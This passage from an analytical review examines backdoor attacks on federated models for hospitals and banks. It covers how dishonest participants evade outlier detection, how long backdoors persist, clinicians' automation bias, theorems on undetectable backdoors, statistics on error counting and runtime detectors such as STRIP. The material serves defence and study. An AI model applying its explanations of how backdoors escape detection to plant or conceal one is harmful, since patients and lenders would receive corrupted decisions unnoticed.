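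Karami and colleagues explain that such updates resemble those of an honest hospital with different patients. Hospitals with typical patients score higher for their contribution to accuracy, whether or not they are honest. In one run with very uneven data, a dishonest hospital had the highest score throughout because its patients happened to resemble the test set. In the final round, a second dishonest hospital scored 0.039, while the honest hospitals scored between 0.017 and 0.118, so at least one honest hospital looked less useful than a dishonest one.

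The paper states that its detector raised no false alarms in several experiments, but its own figures contradict this. With four dishonest hospitals adding random noise, the detector caught all four and had an F1 score of 80%. That combination is possible only if about two-thirds of the alarms were correct:

2 × 0.667 × 1 / (0.667 + 1) = 0.80

With four dishonest hospitals and six honest ones, the detector also flagged about two of the honest ones. For another attack on a smaller set of brain scans, the paper gives an F1 score of 98% in one place and 63% in another, under what appear to be the same conditions.

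The claim that the system protects the model even when detection fails is also doubtful. Accuracy stayed at about 64% in nearly all the additional runs, including many with no defence. It did not fall even when six of the ten hospitals reversed their updates, which should outweigh the honest ones if the system combines updates by anything close to averaging. The study is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, though it is useful evidence that honest and dishonest updates overlap.

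A false alarm can harm patients. If the only children's hospital in a consortium sends the most unusual updates, excluding it would make the model worse for children. A small consortium can at least call the hospital to ask about its scanners and patients before dropping an update.

### Whether a backdoor fades

Continued training on honest data can overwrite a backdoor after the dishonest member leaves. Dao and colleagues counted the rounds it took for a backdoor's success rate to fall below 50%. Under plain averaging, a simple trigger lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on handwriting. A rare natural input lasted 198 rounds on handwriting, because ordinary training data seldom include examples that conflict with what the model has learned about it. In two text models, the success rate of a backdoor planted with enlarged updates stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack.

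The speed also depends on how large a step the coordinator takes when it applies the combined update. With larger steps, the model both learned and forgot the backdoor faster.

Fading does little to protect against a hospital that stays in the consortium until the last round, because once the consortium releases a fixed model, no more honest updates can remove the backdoor. Even the 48 rounds on handwriting are about as many as the five simulated hospitals used for their whole training in the study by Fime and colleagues, though the amount of training per round differs.

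A hospital can also retrain the released model on its own records. Fenaux and colleagues removed a simple backdoor, planted by one of 20 participants, by retraining on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The average participant held 2,400, so a single participant might have enough data. They had to limit each training step because the original retraining method often ruined the model. Their theory predicts that backdoors which change the model more are harder to remove without losing accuracy. Combining this retraining with a check for outlying updates worked best, and three such combinations worked in every setting they tested.

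These results come from tests on photographs. Retraining removed backdoors less reliably in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments on tabular data. A hospital that retrains a model without knowing the trigger cannot directly check whether the backdoor is gone.

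## Studies of clinicians and fraud analysts given wrong outputs

A backdoor that survives training and validation may still do no harm if a person sees the wrong output and overrules it. Researchers can study this by deliberately giving people wrong predictions, without attacking a model. Their results are evidence about one factor in the earlier harm formula, the share of wrong outputs that staff act on without catching the error. In the hospital network example, that share was half.

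### Clinicians given biased predictions

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. Two cases came without AI predictions and six came with them, and in three of those six the model was systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

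Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The biased model's explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet adding them improved accuracy by only about two points, a difference small enough to be chance.

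The biased predictions in this trial resemble those of a backdoored model with a natural trigger, since the errors followed features of the patient. But each clinician saw at most three biased predictions, which left little chance to notice a pattern. The accuracy figure also combines three diagnoses, so it does not show what share of the wrong predictions the clinicians accepted.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

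| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway, because the radiologists also misjudged about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was right. A wrong category also does not always change a patient's treatment.

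*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high. It adds that the ten correct suggestions established the system's credibility. This part of the experiment is realistic for a backdoor, since a backdoored model may give staff good advice for months before a trigger appears.

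### Advice before and after a doctor's own judgement

Wrong AI output can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six vignettes with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9%. The group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If that difference is an average over all six vignettes, and the groups scored the same on the three without errors, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points.

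According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some avoided the errors by not asking. The trial had no group without AI, so its result combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. This comparison is useful for studying backdoors because the realistic alternative to a backdoored model is usually a sound one.

Dermatologists were much harder to mislead in the experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The 223 participants each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. They recorded their own judgement first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in five of the 24 cases, and the participants knew its overall accuracy was about 80%.

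The dermatologists received wrong advice 1,115 times in total. Their results for those cases were as follows:

| First judgement | Cases | Correct after wrong advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

When the AI was wrong, dermatologists who had first judged the case correctly kept their judgement 86% of the time. Yet 625 of the 1,115 cases with a wrong AI output (56%) still ended in a wrong answer, mostly because the dermatologist had been wrong from the start. A hospital that counts only the cases in which a doctor drops a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one would therefore overestimate how many wrong outputs its doctors stop. The dermatologists' independence also led them to reject correct outputs. When their first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases.

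Having to commit to an answer first may explain why these doctors deferred so much less than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. But the tasks also differed, and neither study varied the order of judgement and advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

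Warning physicians about a particular case may help more than showing them the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers, though the estimates are very imprecise.

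A hospital could apply the traffic light to a federated model only if the models behind the traffic light came from outside the federation. Another member's copy of the shared model would contain the same backdoor and produce the same wrong output.

### False alarms and false all-clears

A false alarm reports a disease or fraud that isn't there, and a false all-clear misses a real one. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the effects of the two separately. Radiologists examined the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. In the last three sessions they saw results from a sham AI, which wrongly marked four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. The table gives the radiologists' error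 rates on those 12 cases.

| Session | Missed cancers | Unnecessary follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A false all-clear made the radiologists miss roughly eight to twelve times as many cancers. At miss rates of 20.7% to 33.0%, the 18 false all-clears in the earlier hospital example would lead to about four to six missed diagnoses a year instead of nine.

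Those rates are rough, because the analysis covers only five radiologists and four such cases. All the participating radiologists also co-wrote the paper, although they learned the study's true purpose only afterwards. The outlines may have helped less than the table suggests, because the session with outlines always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image three times.

The radiologists were no better at resisting false alarms than false all-clears, but false alarms are easier to discover. The patient has a CT scan, which costs money and causes worry but will usually show that there is no tumour, giving the hospital a record of the model's mistake. A patient who gets a false all-clear goes home, and the mistake may stay unknown until symptoms appear. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* similarly divides automation bias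 into following wrong advice and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt.

People can catch a model's misses when they examine every case. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times. They were right 76 times, and in 52 of those cases the AI had missed a fracture. The count leaves out errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they caught.

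Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested radiologists as second readers of mammograms. Each second reader saw the marks left by a first reader, which was either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. The odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. People therefore don't always defer more to machines, but the extra corrections were mainly of false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 misses (38%). With so few misses, the difference between these rates could be due to chance.

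The difference is much larger when nobody examines the cases the model clears. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates what would happen if an AI system removed low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. The system, which no one had attacked, ruled out 223 cancers. In ordinary practice, radiologists had missed 82 of these but recalled the other 141 women for further tests, so those women would have lost a diagnosis they actually received. The net loss would shrink to between 95 and 134 diagnoses if the radiologists used their lighter workload to find some of the 66 cancers they had missed among the remaining mammograms.

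A short formula combines the two conditions for stopping a false all-clear:

uncaught share = 1 − r × c

Here r is the share of cleared cases that a person examines, and c is the share of wrong all-clears that this person catches. If radiologists examine every scan and catch 67% of the wrong all-clears, as in the worst session of Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, 33% remain uncaught. If they examine only a random 5% of cleared scans, about 97% remain uncaught (1 − 0.05 × 0.67). Even perfect reviewers would leave 95% uncaught, so better training or explanations could lower the uncaught share by only about two percentage points.

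An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose whether the model misses real cases or raises false alarms. Missed cases usually serve the attacker better, whether the aim is fraud or delayed treatment. False alarms can also do damage, but each one goes to the clinicians or fraud analysts best placed to notice the error.

### Fraud analysts and lenders

The experiments with fraud analysts used the scores of an ordinary model, not planted errors, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts who saw a model's score decided faster but less accurately than analysts who saw only the transaction data. Both accuracy and the share of frauds caught fell by about 10%. Analysts who also saw an explanation from LIME, a method that estimates which facts influenced a prediction, caught only 27% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate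 transactions.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a second experiment in the same setting, with a more realistic share of frauds. This time the score made analysts more accurate, and explanations added nothing. The gains in accuracy did not always save money, because missing a fraud and blocking a good customer have very different costs. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) also reports that none of three kinds of explanation reduced lost revenue compared with showing the score alone. Because the results of the first and second experiments differ on whether an ordinary score helps, neither is a good basis for predicting how analysts would respond to a corrupted one.

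Which cases analysts review matters more for backdoors than how skilled the analysts are. The transactions in these experiments had scores near the threshold between approval and rejection, where a human opinion is most useful. Suppose a bank approves every payment with a risk score below 0.4, blocks those above 0.6, and sends the rest to analysts. A backdoor that lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.9 to 0.5 sends it to an analyst, but one that lowers the score to 0.1 gets the payment approved without review.

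None of these experiments reports what share of payments a bank approves without review, and the lending studies below don't report that share for credit either. The 95% in the earlier payment example is therefore still an assumption. A bank could measure its own share by counting how many of its approved payments an employee opened before the money left.

There is even less evidence on lending. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study on loans between private individuals. Participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, but they tended to be worse at telling them apart when the AI also showed a predicted outcome. The study does not establish how professional loan officers would behave. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites research by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, in which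 most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's findings. Managers who keep to their own views could reject a loan that a backdoored model wrongly recommends, but only if the decision is theirs to make.

### From an experiment to a working day

Diseases are far more common in these experiments than in ordinary practice. Half of the X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' study showed lung cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) also used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, partly to study how high prevalence affects radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues used a prevalence of 0.6% to represent a screening population. A radiologist who expects nearly every mammogram to be normal has less reason to question an all-clear, so the experiments may understate how many false all-clears radiologists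 accept.

Wrong advice was also far more frequent in these studies than it would be from a backdoored model. The advice was wrong for 30% of the main set in the mammography experiment and for half of the vignettes given to the misled group in the ChatGPT trial. People have much less chance to become suspicious of a model that is wrong only when a rare trigger appears.

Other differences may have the opposite effect. Doctors in practice can look at earlier scans, examine the patient or ask a colleague, and their mistakes have real consequences. But Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they may also be more tired than the radiologists in the study, who often took part on days set aside for research or administration. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, call for more evidence from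 interactive settings, where a doctor questions a patient while the AI makes suggestions.

A backdoor's errors may be easier to recognize individually than a model's ordinary ones. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the cancers that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm across, against 15.7 mm for all cancers, and small tumours are hard for people to see too. A backdoor can make a model clear a scan with a large, obvious tumour that an attentive radiologist would probably catch. Küper and colleagues' experiment is closer to this situation, because they randomly chose which cases would get wrong advice, regardless of difficulty.

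Clinicians who catch individual errors of this kind may still not recognize that they are related. In the earlier example, the backdoor caused nine or ten wrong outputs a year across five hospitals. If each hospital has ten radiologists who share the work equally, each radiologist would see one about every five years and would have no reason to connect it with a colleague's case. The connection is easier to notice if the trigger is a feature of patients who all attend the same specialist clinic, where one doctor might see several wrong all-clears within a few months.

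## What theory says about the limits of detection

Staff who each see one of a backdoor's errors every five years are unlikely to discover the backdoor. To find it, a hospital would have to test the model, check every input to the model, or count errors across the whole network. Computer scientists have proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical test or check, though under assumptions that only partly fit a federation. Counting errors fails because a rare trigger hardly changes the total.

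### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. Ordinary validation and random spot checks by the bank would both miss the backdoor.

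The bank's other options depend on its access to the model. It may only be able to query the model by submitting applications and seeing the decisions, or it may also be able to inspect all the parameters.

For a bank that can only query a model, the result applies to every kind of model. Any supplier can add a backdoor such that no efficient test finds even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction isn't designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the parameters, but even that person could not find an input that triggers it.

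For a bank that can inspect the model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger but narrower result, which covers two simple types of neural network with a single hidden layer. No efficient test, even one that uses all the parameters and the training data, can tell a backdoored network from a sound one noticeably better than guessing. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

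"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The guarantee describes what happens as models grow, so it gives no exact figure for a particular model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims backdoors that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power. It also finds that someone without the key to the earlier lattice-based backdoor can find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. That backdoor is therefore hard to detect but gives its owner little advantage over ordinary adversarial examples.

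The bank could try to disable a backdoor it cannot find, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive any amount of further training by the usual method. The bank could also average the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each application. This works only if the bank's alterations are larger than the attacker's, and large alterations make the model less accurate. Finally, the bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company trained the model as agreed, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

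### Recognizing a triggered input

A backdoor that nobody can find in the model might still be recognizable when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a sound model from a known class of models, and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
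3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different output from the sound model on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the sound model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the model, and would win half the time by guessing at random. Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

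If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class of models is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but has no such guarantee otherwise.

In the winning method, the defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect model's outputs, and trains a new model on them. If the attacker changed the output on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one in five chance of containing any of them. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input in question if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it.

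For ε = 1/1,000, each sample has 200 inputs, and the bound in the proof gives a success rate of about 95% for a class with a VC dimension of 3. A class with a VC dimension of 100 would need an ε of about 1/30,000 for the same rate. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

The method described so far can take too long to be practical, but Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Decision trees have an even faster defence. A tree classifies each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and singling out a few inputs takes a long series. The defender therefore flags any input that takes unusually many tests to classify. The proof assumes that all combinations of test results are equally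 common, which is not true of payments. It also covers only single trees, whereas random forests and XGBoost combine many.

The negative result concerns the class of all programs of manageable size. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave the same. Under those assumptions, no efficient defender can recognize a backdoor's trigger noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model like the one in their proof. They add that a defender who knew enough about how the attacker built the model could easily recognize the trigger.

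### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model on other, randomly chosen inputs, where its answers are probably correct, and works out the answer from those. The defender never relies on the model's own answer to the suspicious input.

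Suppose a model predicts a lender's average loss on a loan, and the true loss is 2% of the amount. The model correctly predicts losses of $200 on $10,000 and $400 on $20,000, but it predicts no loss on a $50,000 application that carries a trigger. If the lender knows that the true relation is a straight line, it can ignore this prediction and extend the line through the other two points, which gives $1,000. It repeats the calculation with other pairs of loans and takes the median, so that a few wrong predictions don't change the result.

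The method magnifies small errors. If the model had predicted $410 for the second loan, the line would give $1,040, so an error of $10 would become one of $40. In the basic version of the method, the magnification is proportional to the number of facts in each input, so a model that uses 100 facts about each applicant would have to be very accurate for the result to be useful.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods can correct a model's answers one at a time when the truth is close to a straight-line relation or a polynomial. Another method produces an entire clean model, and works for certain yes-or-no rules, including small decision trees. All the proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible values. The only thing they assume about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. If the truth has no structure to exploit, the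 defender needs about as many correctly labelled cases as it would take to train a new model.

### What carries over to a federation

The undetectable backdoors of 2022 assume an attacker who trains the whole model, or at least controls all the random numbers. A dishonest hospital in a federation normally does neither, because the coordinator supplies the starting parameters and averages the updates. The proofs for models open to inspection also require the random part of the finished network to follow an exact statistical distribution, which is hard to impose for a participant that controls only part of an average. The theorems therefore neither show nor rule out that a single participant can plant an undetectable backdoor. An attacker who replaces the shared model late in training, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, comes much closer to choosing the final parameters.

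The theorems apply more directly to whoever supplies a federation's starting model. A consortium that begins with a vendor's network is in much the same position as the bank that outsourced its loan model, and vetting the members would not guard against a backdoor from the vendor. The members can at least inspect the shared model, since each holds a full copy, whereas a hospital that sends its scans to a vendor's server can only query the model.

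The results of Christiano and colleagues apply less well to federated training. Their defences assume a randomly chosen trigger, while a fraudster picks his own. Their negative result, like the 2022 theorems, assumes the attacker chooses the entire model, but a participant in federated training controls only its own updates. The method that removes backdoors without finding them could also be used on a federated model, because it doesn't depend on how the backdoor got in. But it requires the correct answers to follow a simple formula, and nobody knows of one that links the pixels of a scan to a diagnosis or one that identifies fraud.

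*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels of its training examples. An attacker can plant one only if the training process can learn from examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many representative, correctly labelled examples could use the same process to learn the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. When the trigger rule was simple but secret, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was too hard to learn, both stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

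The proof does not cover a participant that manipulates its update directly. Even against an attacker who cannot do that, the defender needs the triggered cases. If an attacker used 250 of them and ten triggered scans arrive each year, the defender would need 25 years to collect as many, even if someone recognized every one. Kaneko also tried generating examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well for simple rules but usually failed when the trigger was a combination of ten separate strings of text.

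### How many cases an error count needs

Most of these theorems concern sophisticated attackers. The limit on counting errors applies to any backdoor, however crude, and requires no cryptography.

Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, one case in 1,000 carries a trigger, and the model gets every triggered case wrong. The total error rate rises only from 5% to 5.095%, because the model would have got 5% of the triggered cases wrong anyway (0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095).

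With n labelled cases, chance moves the measured error rate by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal rate. The hospital wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, so it sets the alarm 1.645 of these standard errors above p. To have an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of crossing that line, the true rate must lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. The rise, δ, therefore has to equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

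n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² p(1 − p)/δ²

For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.00095, n is about 325,000. A network that reads 100,000 scans a year would need more than three years to reach that number, even if every true diagnosis were available immediately.

The required number grows with the square of the trigger's rarity. The last column of the table shows how many random cases are needed for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger.

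| Cases with the trigger | Rise in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Triggered cases among them | Cases needed to include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 3,250 | 33 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 points | 325,000 | 325 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 32.5 million | 3,250 | 30,000 |

A trigger that is ten times rarer causes ten times as many wrong outputs before the hospital is likely to notice, whereas in the game above a rarer trigger is easier to recognize.

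Assuming that the model gets every triggered case wrong makes detection look easier than it is. In the hospital example, only a fifth of the triggered scans showed disease. A model that calls them all healthy is right about the other four fifths, so its error rate on triggered scans rises only from 5% to 20%. The overall error rate then rises by 0.015 percentage points, and the hospital would need about 13 million labelled scans to detect the change. It would need fewer if it counted only missed disease. If the model normally misses 5% of ill patients, the hospital would need scans from 325,000 ill patients, or about 1.6 million scans in total if a fifth of all patients are ill.

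The formula also treats the normal error rate as known and constant. On a validation set of 10,000 cases, chance alone can shift the measured rate by more than twice the rise the hospital is looking for. A new scanner or a slightly older group of patients could easily raise the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and the overall error rate alone would not show whether drift or a backdoor was the cause, however many cases the hospital checked. Repeated checks add false alarms. With a 5% risk of a false alarm at each of 12 independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

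### Knowing where to look

If all the triggered patients attend one clinic that handles 1% of the network's cases, one in ten of that clinic's patients carries the trigger, and its error rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. About 50 labelled cases from the clinic would give the same 80% chance of noticing the rise. The formula above gives 33, but it underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. If the network handles 100,000 scans a year, the clinic produces 50 cases in less than three weeks.

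If the hospital knew the trigger, two misdiagnosed cases containing it would be strong evidence of a backdoor, because a sound model with a 5% error rate would get both wrong only once in 400 times (0.05²).

A hospital that does not know which group to watch can watch many. If it watches 100 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect five false alarms per check. Lowering the risk to 0.05% per group brings the overall risk of a false alarm to about 5%, but raises the number of cases needed from the clinic to roughly 150, still a tiny fraction of 325,000. The approach fails if the trigger is spread evenly over all the groups, as a pattern of missing values might be.

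Searching for the trigger in random cases also requires a minimum sample size. If a share q of cases carries the trigger, the chance that n random cases include none is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn). This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, the formula used for the last column of the table. If one case in 1,000 carries the trigger, a reviewer needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. A triggered case would be among about 150 ordinary errors, so the reviewer could easily overlook it.

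The rule also works in reverse. If experts examined 10,000 random cases and were certain that none had a trigger, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases carry one. That result is of little help against a fraudster's trigger, which may not appear in any payment until he first uses it, so the bank could examine every past record without finding an example.

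## Experiments on detecting backdoored behaviour in use

Detecting a backdoor by counting errors takes an impractical number of cases, and the hospital has to wait for the true diagnoses. A *runtime detector* works without diagnoses, checking each input or output while the model is in use and flagging suspicious cases. A hospital can also scan the model itself for signs of a backdoor, before or after release. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule out either method, because they assume an attacker with unusual control over training. Cruder backdoors may leave traces that a simple check can find.

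Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the input | Each case | The model's output probabilities and some clean cases |
| Comparing activations | Each case, or each training record | The model's parameters and clean cases |
| Disagreement | Each case | A second model without the same backdoor |
| Trigger scan | The model | Usually the parameters and some clean cases |
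| Explanation map | Each case | The parameters and a person to read the map |

Members of a federation can meet most of these needs because each holds a full copy of the shared model. But a hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server usually cannot see the model's parameters.

Most of the evidence comes from small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% tested their method on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Many papers also do not report how a defence behaves when there is no attack, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Detection gets worse when the attacker anticipates the check, but the papers almost never test against such an attacker.

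### Altering the input

A strong trigger produces the attacker's output whatever else the image contains. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test. Their method works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run all the copies through the model.
3. For each copy n, calculate the entropy of the output, H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, where y_i is the probability the model gives to class i.
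4. Average the results: H = (1/N) Σ H_n.
5. Flag the image if H is below a threshold.

Entropy (H) measures uncertainty. If the model gives two digits a probability of 0.5 each, H is 1. If it gives one digit 0.99 and another 0.01, H is 0.08. Given a picture of an 8 blended with a 3, a sound model should spread its probability across several digits, so H is high. If a trigger survives the blending, the model still gives one digit a high probability, so H is low. The defender runs clean images through the same procedure and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of them fall below it.

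Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each setting, usually with 100 copies per image. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the check caught every triggered image at false-alarm rates of both 1% and 0.5%. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the images with one trigger at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the paper's claim that this rate always kept misses below 1% is slightly wrong, though the detection rates are still excellent. With ten copies, the check added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took about 5.

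These results may not carry over to a model that looks for one disease. Such a model classifies most scans as healthy, and may well classify a blend of two healthy scans as healthy with high confidence. Low entropy would then be normal, so it would not reveal that a trigger had made the model miss a disease. The problem should be worse for payments, since nearly all of them are legitimate. Blending each scan only with scans that show disease might help, but Gao and colleagues drew their clean images at random.

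They also concede that the method may miss a backdoor that works only on certain classes. They expect this kind of backdoor to be harder to plant in federated learning, because a participant cannot alter classes that belong to others. This gives hospitals little protection, because each one has scans of both ill and healthy patients. The method might also miss a natural trigger such as low bone density, a diffuse feature that may not remain visible after blending the way a bold mark does.

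*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to other kinds of data by replacing image blending with other alterations. A recent test on time series was much less encouraging. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP and two newer detectors to models that forecast road traffic, weather and the state of electrical transformers. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

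| Detector | AUC across three datasets and two attacks |
|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.30–0.52 |
| TeCo | 0.48–0.61 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.32–0.49 |

An AUC of 0.30 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually gives the clean input a higher suspicion score than the backdoored one. STRIP also took 85 to 111 times as long as the forecast alone.

The attacker in these tests altered only 30% of the variables in a series. Nguyen and colleagues found that defences which filter whole training records fail partly because the unaltered variables dilute the signal. Intensive-care records have a similar form, and a trigger could affect only a few of the measurements. But the models in the intensive-care experiments predict one of two outcomes instead of a series of future values, so the poor results suggest only that these defences might fail there too.

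### Comparing internal activations

A neural network turns an input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A backdoored model may reach the answer "healthy" by a different route when the trigger is present, and the activations may then look unusual. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how unusual they are:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations for the new case, μ is their average over known clean cases, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together.

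Suppose two activations both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A case with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, while a case with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, even though each value is just as far from its average. The hospital would set a threshold that few clean cases exceed and flag every case above it.

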